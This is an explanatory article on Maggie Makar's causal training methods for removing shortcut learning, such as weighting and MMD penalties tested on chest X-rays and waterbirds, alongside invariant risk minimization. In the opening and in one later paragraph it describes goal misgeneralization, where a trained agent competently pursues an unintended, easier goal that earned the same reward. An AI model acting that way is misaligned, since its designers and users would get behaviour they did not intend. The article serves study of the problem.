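# Maggie Makar's causal methods against shortcut learning, and their bearing on goal misgeneralization

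## Shortcut learning, underspecification and Makar's research

Shortcut learning is a common fault in machine learning in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has little to do with what the model's builders wanted it to recognize. Maggie Makar, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designs training methods that use assumptions about cause and effect to prevent this. AI alignment researchers study a related fault, goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

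The usual example of a shortcut is a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write that the network gets it wrong when the cow stands on a beach. It may also label a green hillside with no animal on it as a "herd of grazing sheep".

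The shortcut here is grass. A shortcut is an easily learned feature that predicts the label in the training data, but whose link to the label can change when the model is used. The association between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, because it does not reflect the relationship the model is meant to learn. The move from pasture to beach is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later applied to.

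Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so a shortcut that works in the first part also works in the second. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved. People would sort these pictures by shape, but a rule based on position fits the training set just as well, and so does one that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much, because most cows in a larger set of photographs would still be on grass.

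In medicine, one classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### Causal graphs and the chest X-ray

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) also use chest X-rays, training a classifier to tell pneumonia from a clear scan when the patient's sex is a possible shortcut. Their causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others, has one arrow from disease to image and another from sex to image. The researchers assume that neither disease nor sex causes the other, so they join the two only with a dashed two-headed arrow, which shows that they can still be correlated in a dataset.

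Such links often come from confounding, in which a third variable influences both of the others. If one hospital treats mostly women and also receives the region's worst pneumonia cases, pooled records from several hospitals will show an association between sex and pneumonia that has nothing to do with biology. Makar and colleagues produced their link by hand. They under-sampled women without pneumonia, and in the resulting training set nine women in ten had the disease while nine men in ten did not. (Strictly speaking this is a selection effect, but the dashed arrow covers it equally well.)

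Suppose the lungs on a scan would look the same with or without pneumonia. Based on the training set, the best estimate of the chance of pneumonia is then 90% if the patient is a woman and 10% if the patient is a man. A model that infers sex from the image and adjusts its estimate accordingly will therefore be more accurate on that dataset. Among patients where half of each sex has pneumonia, the same adjustment only adds error.

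Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray is also a case of anti-causal prediction: the model works back from an effect, the image, to its cause, the disease. The direction matters because it suggests which parts of the problem can change. With Y for disease, V for sex and X for the image, the joint distribution splits into three factors:

P(Y, V, X) = P(Y) · P(V | Y) · P(X | Y, V)

The last factor describes how a chest appears on a scan, given the patient's sex and whether they are sick, and there is some reason to expect it to stay the same across hospitals. The middle factor, the mix of men and women among the sick and the healthy, varies with the local patients and how a hospital collects its data. Makar and colleagues consider only shifts in which P(V | Y) changes arbitrarily and everything else stays the same. This restriction matters because a new type of scanner, for example, would change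 the last factor, which their graph does not account for.

### Underspecification

Where the lungs show the disease clearly, a model could ignore sex and still score as well as any other. Training often fails to find such a model even when one exists. Makar builds on the explanation D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Earlier researchers had noticed such families of equally good models, under names like "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour and colleagues showed how these families occur in working deep-learning systems and used them to explain why models fail after release.

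One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only this rate. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. About 30% of the population is infectious at the peak under the first pair of values, but less than 5% under the second. The forecast therefore depends on the initial values used by the fitting program.

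D'Amour and colleagues use the term "structural failure" for another, earlier explanation of why models fail in deployment. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs don't contain, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. In deployment, the network helps make the diagnosis, so the lesions haven't been marked yet. Retraining it with a different random seed would not help, because any copy that does as well as possible on the training data also relies on the ink.

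An underspecified problem is more hopeful, because a sound model is among the top scorers, even though the training data give no grounds for choosing it. Getting rid of the ink lowers accuracy on the original photographs, whereas steering an underspecified procedure toward a sound model may not. It does require outside information, such as a causal assumption, an extra label, or examples that break the correlation. D'Amour and colleagues connect the ambiguity to a lack of overlap, where overlap means that every relevant combination of label and shortcut occurs in the training data. For example, if no cow in the data stands on sand, nothing in the data separates cow from grass.

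A pneumonia model's reliance on the patient's sex can be due to underspecification or be a structural failure, depending on how clear the scans are. If the lungs show the diagnosis on every scan, a model can diagnose pneumonia without using sex, so any reliance on it comes from underspecification. If many scans are ambiguous, the best model for the training data does use sex, and the failure is structural.

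To test how much underspecification matters in practice, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

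The spread in accuracy points to underspecification, because the copies differed only by chance. The drop in the average may mean only that pixelated pictures are hard. Picking the copy that did best on clean photographs would not have helped, because accuracy there correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted pictures, and the confidence intervals all included zero. More pretraining data and a bigger network helped only partly. Thirty versions of such a network averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On pictures with badly altered contrast, however, they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies did, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8.

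### Shortcuts in language models

D'Amour and colleagues also tested reliance on gender stereotypes, which, unlike pixelation, are a shortcut. They made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, and had each judge how similar pairs of sentences were. Accuracy hardly varied, but how far a version relied on stereotypes depended partly on its seed. The correlation between real employment statistics and the versions' tendency to match professions with "a man" or "a woman" ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

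Language models have since grown enormously, but they still learn shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied an easily overlooked shortcut, the link between sentence structure and subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on about 21,600 examples built from Wikipedia facts, and gave each kind of fact its own grammatical pattern. Statements about countries, for example, used a different sequence of parts of speech from statements about genres. The wording was neutral, such as "X has an association with Y", so that grammar was the only clue to the subject. They then swapped the patterns.

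The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly when they were written in their usual pattern and 40% when they were written in a pattern borrowed from another subject. The 7-billion version fell from 92% to 51% and the 1-billion version from 93% to 42%, so larger models did not clearly handle the change better. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still produced the original answer 93% of the time.

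In this artificial setup, each pattern appeared with only one subject during fine-tuning, so the two were perfectly correlated. This is the lack of overlap that D'Amour and colleagues describe. Shaib and colleagues then looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. On questions about the sentiment of short texts, with some words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% in familiar patterns and 48% in unfamiliar ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both.

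These later figures are weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset in question. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly in it, which by itself would make the model look worse on the remaining patterns. They tested no reasoning models, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unknown.

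### Makar's case for causal assumptions

Makar wrote her doctoral thesis at MIT under the computer scientist John Guttag, with most of its applications in health care. In the abstract of *Machine learning and causality* (2021), she lists several ways models fail unexpectedly, including that "arbitrary choices in the training algorithm lead to vastly different models". This describes underspecification, though she doesn't use the term. She was already working with D'Amour, the last author of the chest X-ray paper, and did part of the work for that paper as an intern at Google Research. The paper gives underspecification as the reason shortcuts are hard to remove without extra supervision, and its method relies on a label for the shortcut. Makar moved to Michigan as a postdoctoral fellow in 2021 and joined the faculty in 2023.

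Makar makes her general argument in the abstract of a talk for the University of Michigan's *Statistics Department Seminar Series*. She writes that causal assumptions are "structural constraints that restrict the space of plausible data-generating processes" and that they can make estimates more robust and more efficient.

In an underspecified problem, many models fit the training data equally well, so something other than the data has to decide among them. Assuming that the link between sex and pneumonia is an accident of data collection rules out every model whose answers depend on sex. The remaining models will hold up better when the mix of patients changes, and because there are fewer of them, choosing well takes fewer examples. Both gains, in robustness and in efficiency, depend on the assumption being true. A mistaken graph can rule out the best model, and the training data may not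 reveal the mistake, since they could not distinguish between the models to begin with.

Her current project, "From Fragile to Fortified: Harnessing Causal Reasoning for Trustworthy Machine Learning with Unreliable Data", addresses that difficulty. A CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty, funds the work. According to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Maggie Makar receives NSF CAREER Award to develop machine learning models*, she wants to develop training methods that stop models from encoding correlations that conflict with known causal mechanisms, and ways to measure how uncertain a prediction is when causal knowledge has gaps. The main application is managing chronic pain, where she hopes clinicians' knowledge of causes can make up for incomplete records.

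Makar has also used causal methods to study companies that game predictive models. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) develop a way to rank health insurers and other agents by how willing they are to manipulate a model's inputs, for example by exaggerating diagnoses to raise government payments. In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) estimate the share of reports that are false, using the fact that an invented illness, unlike a real one, has no later effects.

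Makar does not appear to have made any public statement on AI alignment. Among her papers, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), by Matton, Picard and colleagues with Makar as last author, comes closest. It describes large language models' (LLMs') reliance on shortcuts as "a major impediment to LLM safety and reliability". The comparison between her methods and goal misgeneralization is therefore not hers. It rests on a resemblance between shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization. If an agent's training never separates the intended goal from an easier one that earns the same reward, its designers face much the same ambiguity as the builders of a classifier trained on images in which every cow stands on grass.

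## Removing a shortcut that has been labelled

Makar and colleagues train their chest X-ray classifier with an auxiliary label for the shortcut on every training example, which ordinary training does not use. For X-rays this label is the patient's sex, and for photographs of animals it could be the type of background. The label is needed only during training, because the finished model makes predictions from the image alone.

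Training uses the label to weight each example, so that the data resemble a population in which disease and sex are unrelated, and to compute a penalty that discourages the model from encoding sex. Other researchers had used such weights and penalties separately, and Makar and colleagues argue that they are particularly effective together.

### Assumptions

The method starts from the causal graph that links pneumonia (Y), sex (V) and the scan (X). Y and V are binary.

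Makar and colleagues also assume that the scan X contains some information, X*, that carries every effect of the disease and none of the effects of sex. A function e must exist that extracts it, so that X* = e(X), but nobody has to know this function in advance. The assumption is plausible for pneumonia, because the disease looks much the same in men and women. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) gives an example where it fails. Heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so a model cannot read the trace properly while ignoring age.

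Finally, the training data need overlap, which here means both sick and healthy patients of each sex.

### Risk invariance

A model's risk is its expected error on a given distribution. A model is risk-invariant if its risk is the same on every distribution in a stated family. The family here contains every distribution that differs from the training distribution only in P(V | Y), the proportions of men and women among the sick and among the healthy.

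Invariance alone does not make a model useful, since a model that gave every patient a 30% chance of pneumonia would also be invariant. Makar and colleagues want the most accurate invariant model. They find it using the family's unconfounded distribution, P°, in which disease and sex are statistically independent.

Under P°, a patient's sex is unrelated to the diagnosis, so the rest of the scan adds no information about the diagnosis beyond X*, and the best predictor uses X* alone. Since X* depends only on the disease, and the share of sick patients is fixed, this predictor makes the same errors at the same rate in every population in the family. No other invariant model can do better in any of these populations, because it would then also do better under P°, where this predictor is already the best possible. The task is therefore to learn the best predictor for P° from data drawn from a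 different distribution.

### Weighting the examples

Makar and colleagues do this by giving each training example the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

Each example's weight is how often its combination of label and shortcut would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it occurs in the training data. In the X-ray training set, 30% of all patients but 90% of the women have pneumonia, so a healthy woman's scan gets a weight of 7 and a sick woman's gets one third.

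A simpler case shows a drawback of weighting. Suppose Y and V each equal 1 in half the examples and disagree in a fraction a of them. Each disagreeing example gets weight 0.5/a, and each agreeing one gets 0.5/(1 − a). With 1,000 examples and a = 0.1, the 100 disagreeing examples count five times each, so they have as much total influence as the other 900.

The estimates then depend heavily on those 100 examples. The effective sample size, a common measure of this effect, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it equals 4a(1 − a)n. For n = 1,000 it is 360 at a = 0.1 and about 40 at a = 0.01, where ten examples carry half the total weight. At a = 0 the weight is undefined because its formula divides by zero. Weighting therefore could not have helped with the fine-tuning data of Shaib and colleagues, which lacked overlap.

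In deep neural networks, the weights can also lose their early influence as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this happens if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Once it classifies every example correctly, there are no mistakes left for the weights to emphasize. This fading is not universal. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), earlier researchers had always shown it with exponentially tailed losses, a class of error measures that includes the logistic loss Makar and colleagues use. L2 regularization, which penalizes large model parameters, restores some of the weights' influence. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), large reweighted models needed strong L2 regularization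 to do well on their worst group.

### The penalty

The model has two stages. A representation φ turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier h turns those numbers into a prediction. Training chooses both to minimize

Σᵢ uᵢ · ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ for V = 0, φ for V = 1)

The sum is the ordinary training error ℓ, but weighted. The other term, also weighted, compares the representations of men's scans with those of women's scans, and α sets how much this term counts.

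Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between their average values for any function in a chosen class. Makar and colleagues use a class for which the squared MMD is easy to estimate. They score the similarity of every pair of representations, and the score falls toward zero as the two get farther apart. They then add the average similarity among men to the average among women and subtract twice the average between men and women. If the two groups have the same distribution, the result is zero, apart from sampling error. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses MMD in a similar penalty for reward models, which score language models' answers during training.

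Without the weights, this penalty would push the model toward wrong answers. In the X-ray training set, a perfect classifier would flag 90% of the women and 10% of the men. The unweighted penalty increases with that difference, which the model can remove only by misdiagnosing people. In the weighted data, 30% of each sex has pneumonia, so a perfect classifier gives both groups the same distribution of scores and the penalty is zero. Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models, showing that on correlated data, any limit on the MMD tight enough to enforce invariance also excludes the best invariant predictor.

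Applying the penalty separately within each diagnosis avoids the bias without weights. Among the sick alone, or among the healthy alone, a model that uses only X* gives men and women the same distribution of scores, however strongly sex and diagnosis are correlated. But networks train on small batches. If 10% of patients are sick, a batch of 16 scans contains one or two sick patients, too few to compare the sexes.

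### Choosing a model and bounding its error

A model can satisfy the penalty on its training data and still encode sex on new scans. To choose among candidate settings, Makar and colleagues therefore compute the weighted MMD on each of five portions of validation data and discard any model whose average differs significantly from zero. They then take the best performer from the rest. Each test uses only five values, so it may be too weak to detect a model that still uses the shortcut.

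The theory splits the error on a new population into two gaps, one of which is the difference in risk between P° and the new population. If the MMD under P° is at most τ, the risk on any population in the family exceeds the risk under P° by less than 2τ. The proof requires the representation to determine the label exactly, which rules out ambiguous scans.

The other gap lies between the weighted training error and the true risk under P°, and it depends on how freely the model can fit noise. Makar and colleagues analyse it for linear models only. Let Δ be the average difference between the inputs of the two shortcut groups, B₁ the largest extent of the inputs along Δ, and B₂ their largest extent in all other directions. If A limits the size of the parameters, their upper bounds on this freedom are

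- L2 regularization alone: A · √(B₁² + B₂²) / √n
- with the MMD limit added: (A · B₂ + τ · B₁ / ‖Δ‖) / √n

If B₁ is three times B₂, as it might be when backgrounds vary much more than birds, setting the limit τ to 0 cuts the bound to less than a third of its original value. The penalty could therefore reduce the amount of training data needed even when that data contains no spurious correlation. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller actual error, and the analysis does not cover the deep networks used in the experiments. For correlated data, the bound also grows with the largest weight, which is 50 in the example with a = 0.01.

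### The tests on birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues first tried the method on waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto backgrounds. They used gulls and warblers on water or land, with the background as the shortcut. Bird and background were independent in one version and matched 90% of the time in the other. The team trained an image classifier on each version and ran 20 simulations with different data splits and pairings.

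With matched training data, the full method did best, especially when the test pairings differed most from the training ones. The weighted penalty made the biggest difference. An unweighted penalty gave a fairly robust model that performed poorly. With independent training data, all the methods were robust, and the penalized models did best even without a shift, as the theory predicts. But the team had selected a few hundred clear background pictures for these tests. With the full set, which included "water" scenes that were mostly trees, that last advantage disappeared and no method was clearly best.

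They ran five simulations on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They tested each model on data with the training correlation and on shifted data in which pneumonia was equally common in both sexes. The scores are AUROCs, which measure how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training method | Shifted data | Same correlation as in training |
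|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights alone | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Standard training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On shifted data, the full method's lead over weighting alone is about three times the larger of the two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the largest L2 setting the team tried for that baseline was 0.001, and stronger regularization might have narrowed the gap. The full method is also not fully invariant, because its score drops by 0.10 between the two columns, while a model that used only X* would score the same in both.

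The standard network's score of 0.71 is oddly low. In the training distribution, three quarters of the sick patients are women, compared with fewer than 4% of the healthy ones, so a classifier that identified sex perfectly and ignored the lungs would score about 0.86. The standard network is therefore a weak baseline. It had evidently not learned even the shortcut well, perhaps because the team trained it for only ten passes through the data.

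In both tests the experimenters created the correlation themselves, so they knew exactly what the shortcut was and how strong it was. REx, which seeks similar error across different sets of training data, was the only method in the comparison from the literature on learning across environments. The team did not test invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is better known than REx, or Group DRO, which uses the same labels to reduce error in whichever group fares worst. Group DRO is still a common reference point on waterbirds. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists it at 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, which is not comparable with an AUROC.

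A more recent benchmark, Müller and Berens's *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), supports combining the two ingredients. It compared methods on three datasets, including CheXpert with sex as the shortcut. The best models combined rebalanced data with a technique for separating disease features from shortcut features, and they outperformed models trained with rebalancing alone. However, the benchmark used MMD to compare two parts of the representation rather than two groups of patients, so it did not test Makar's penalty.

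### Equal predictions within each diagnosis

Makar and D'Amour connect risk invariance to a fairness criterion called separation. A model satisfies separation if, among patients with the same true diagnosis, its predictions have the same distribution for men and women. In this causal graph, separation guarantees risk invariance. The overall risk is an average over four groups:

R = Σ_y P(y) · [P(V = 0 | y) · R(0, y) + P(V = 1 | y) · R(1, y)]

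R(v, y) is the risk among patients of sex v with diagnosis y. Within the family, only P(V | y), the proportions of men and women with each diagnosis, can change. Under separation, the risk is the same for sick men as for sick women, and the same for healthy men as for healthy women, so changing these proportions does not change the average risk.

Another fairness criterion, independence, requires predictions to have the same overall distribution for men and women. The best invariant predictor violates it whenever one sex is sicker than the other, for the same reason that the unweighted penalty causes bias.

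To test this, Makar and D'Amour returned to CheXpert and trained for 50 passes. They set the correlation slightly differently, so that 90% of the sick were women and 90% of the healthy were men. They then built six test sets in which this share was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

This time the standard network had the best AUROC on data like its training set, but its score fell quickly as the correlation weakened and reversed. The weighted penalty did worse than the standard network in-distribution but better on the test sets least like the training data. The unweighted penalty overcorrected and produced a model that relied on sex in the opposite direction. Models that came closer to satisfying separation had risk that varied less across the six test sets.

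The in-distribution result fits the theory better than the earlier table does, since ignoring sex should reduce in-distribution accuracy somewhat if some scans are ambiguous. The evidence is also limited because Makar and D'Amour trained only 30 models, one for each setting they list. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the test set, which does not capture how much the results would vary with a different random seed.

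### Counterfactual invariance

Separation compares groups, but people often have in mind the stricter requirement that changing the shortcut should not change the prediction for a given case. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalize this as counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. If X(v) is the input as it would have been with the shortcut set to v, a model f is counterfactually invariant when f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all v and v′. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same answer when someone changes the gender of a sentence's subject.

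Nobody can observe the same patient's scan with the other sex, so researchers look for statistical signs of counterfactual invariance. In an anti-causal problem like the X-rays, counterfactual invariance implies separation, but the reverse does not hold. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that such independence conditions put no limit on how often a prediction would change. For example, a model that predicts V for a random half of patients and the opposite of V for the rest makes predictions that are independent of V, yet changing V would flip every one of them. A penalty on group distributions can therefore keep average error steady without ensuring that each person's prediction would stay the same if V changed. Makar and D'Amour claim only risk invariance, partly because it is unclear what it means to change a person's sex and keep everything else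 fixed.

### When the assumptions fail

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot, D'Amour and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the causal graph is wrong. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with a strip of red or blue noise as the shortcut. When the assumptions held, balancing the data raised accuracy on uncorrelated test images from 72% to 88%, and accuracy in the worst group from 38% to 84%.

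They then added a second shortcut, a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only for the noise. Accuracy in the worst group was 56%, and adding an MMD penalty reduced it to chance, probably because the model relied on the cross instead. In another version, the colour of the noise depended jointly on the digit and the shortcut, which violates the assumption about X*. Worst-group accuracy was zero with balancing alone, but adding the penalty improved it considerably.

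Combining balancing with the penalty can also fail when the input causes the label, as when the text of a review determines how helpful readers find it. Makar and colleagues write that their results extend to such problems if the correlation is purely spurious, but Schrouff and colleagues found that balancing creates a new association between the shortcut and the useful part of the text, so the penalty then removes useful information. With Amazon reviews, the penalty worked better on the original data than on balanced data.

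The method also handles only one shortcut with two values. Makar and colleagues suggest that a shortcut with m categories would need a penalty for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Someone also has to identify the shortcut before training. Tools that highlight the parts of an image a model relies on can suggest candidates, but deciding which ones the model should ignore takes knowledge of the problem.

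## Methods for shortcuts that are unknown or badly labelled

Makar and colleagues' method requires the shortcut to be known and correctly labelled. But real records may contain dozens of candidate labels, some of them wrong, and many photo collections have none. Two later papers by Makar and her co-authors address long lists of candidates and labelling errors. Other researchers use no shortcut labels and instead compare data collected under different conditions.

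### Choosing among many labels

*Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification & Removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) starts from a long list of auxiliary labels and identifies which ones mark shortcuts. Its main example is diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. A patient's record might include the type of camera, the patient's sex and whether they have kidney disease. The camera and the patient's sex affect the photograph, so a model can detect them. Kidney disease often accompanies retinopathy but doesn't directly change how the retina looks, so the model doesn't have to be protected against it.

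Zheng and Makar prove that making the diagnosis independent of the labels that directly affect the image is enough for risk invariance, so the other labels can be ignored. This greatly reduces the need for overlap, meaning data for every combination of labels and diagnosis. Twelve yes-or-no labels and a yes-or-no diagnosis can occur in 8,192 combinations, more than most medical datasets could cover, but two labels and a diagnosis can occur in only eight.

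To find the relevant labels, they run two statistical tests on each candidate Vᵢ:

- **Against the diagnosis.** If Vᵢ is independent of Y given all the other labels, discard it.
- **Against the image.** If X still carries information about Vᵢ given Y and all the other labels, keep Vᵢ as a shortcut.

Kidney disease should fail the image test, because the photograph adds no information about the kidneys beyond the diagnosis and the other labels. In theory the image test would be enough by itself, but the test against the diagnosis first shortens the list without using the image.

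Independence tests become weak when a variable has many dimensions, and a photograph has thousands of pixels, so Zheng and Makar compress the image. They train a network on part of the data to predict all the auxiliary labels from the image, then run the image test on its predictions for the rest of the data. The compression loses no relevant information if some network of the chosen type could predict every true shortcut perfectly. For yes-or-no labels, that network's error rate only has to be below the smallest group's share of the data.

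The removal step also had to change, because the earlier weights and the MMD penalty were designed for a shortcut with two values. To get weights for any kind of label, Zheng and Makar shuffle the diagnoses among the patients, which breaks every link between diagnoses and shortcuts. They then train a classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones and use its odds as the weights. They replace the MMD with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence between two variables of any type. It is large when patients with similar representations tend to have similar labels, and zero when representations and labels are independent.

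They tested the selection step on a version of the waterbirds benchmark with 12 labels. Two marked real shortcuts, the background and black patches that imitated camera artifacts. The other ten were related to the type of bird but had no effect on the picture. The method found both shortcuts in all 10 simulations. Without compression, it found both in one simulation and only one of them in the other nine. The full method also gave the best classifier when the researchers reversed the correlations, ahead of one that penalized all 12 labels. However, the method can only find shortcuts that are among the recorded labels, as both were in this test.

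The retinopathy experiment tested only removal, since it had a single, simulated shortcut that Zheng and Makar already knew. They added black patches to 90% of the healthy images and 10% of the diseased ones, then reversed these proportions for testing. On the reversed test data, the full method's AUROC was 0.72, with a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.69 for standard training and 0.68 for weighting alone. The lead over standard training is only about one standard error of the difference, although the paper says the approach "vastly outperforms others" under severe shifts. A caption in the paper calls the standard errors standard deviations, which would make the lead more certain but no larger. On data like the training set, the full method scored 0.91, so its performance was still far from invariant to the shift.

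### Labels with errors

Sometimes the needed label is recorded, but incorrectly for some people. Nafshi and Makar (2024), in *Partial Identification of the Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Mismeasured Data*, give the example of silent heart attacks, which doctors miss more often in women. Some patients labelled "healthy" therefore belong in the other group, and they are not a random sample. This makes the usual estimate of the MMD between the groups unreliable, and collecting more records with the same errors does not fix it.

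Nafshi and Makar calculate a range that must contain the true MMD if a share ε of one group has ended up in the other. For the upper limit, they look for the records that, if moved back, would make the two groups as different as possible, and for the lower limit, those that would make the groups as similar as possible. An exact search would take too long, so their algorithm scores each record by how typical it is of either group, moves a few of the most extreme ones, and repeats.

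Nafshi and Makar tested the ranges on three datasets with ε at 20%. The ranges never missed the true value on two datasets and missed it in 10% of trials on the third. Bootstrap intervals, a standard way to express sampling uncertainty, missed it in 94%, 40% and 25% of trials, because resampling cannot detect that records are in the wrong group. The user has to know ε or estimate it from other data. The experiments measure only differences between groups, not the performance of a classifier trained to reduce the upper limit.

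### Learning from several environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs no label for the shortcut. It uses several datasets, called environments, each collected under one set of conditions, such as in one hospital or country. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Pooling and shuffling the photographs would remove this clue.

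Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with three variables. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Only the rule based on X₁ alone is stable, and only that rule still works if someone sets X₂ to an arbitrary value.

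IRM looks for a representation Φ for which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimize the risk Rᵉ on top of Φ in each environment e

This is hard to solve, because checking each candidate Φ requires solving another optimization problem in every environment. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues minimize

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

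Here Φ is the whole model, and w is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, which adds a penalty. The setting λ sets the weight of this penalty.

They tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that classified every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test, so IRM had removed most of the reliance on colour even though nobody had specified colour as the shortcut.

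### When IRM fails

The theory behind IRM is much weaker than this result suggests. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works for linear models if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently, and the number required grows with the dimension of the input. They had no proof for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple model in which each input mixes two sets of features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between the environmental features and the label varies. Both sets follow normal distributions, and the learner has unlimited data from each environment.

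If the input is a linear mixture, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of the environmental features will usually have the same relation to the label in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation that the combination must satisfy, and with too few equations there is always a solution. A model that uses this combination meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the right predictor, so IRM selects it. Colored MNIST has enough environments, with two environments and one obvious environmental feature, colour. Photographs of animals could differ between countries in hundreds of ways, so IRM might need hundreds of environments.

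For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. It matches the right predictor on almost all the training data, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a model from standard training on nearly every example. If the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97.5% of the time. The proof shows that IRM's penalty cannot rule out such a predictor, but it does not show that training would produce one.

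*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found that the practical penalty can differ so much from the full IRM objective that the model generalizes worse than one from standard training, even on simple problems based on IRM's own examples. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues found that performance can fall dramatically when the spurious correlation is very strong; the same is true of weighting.

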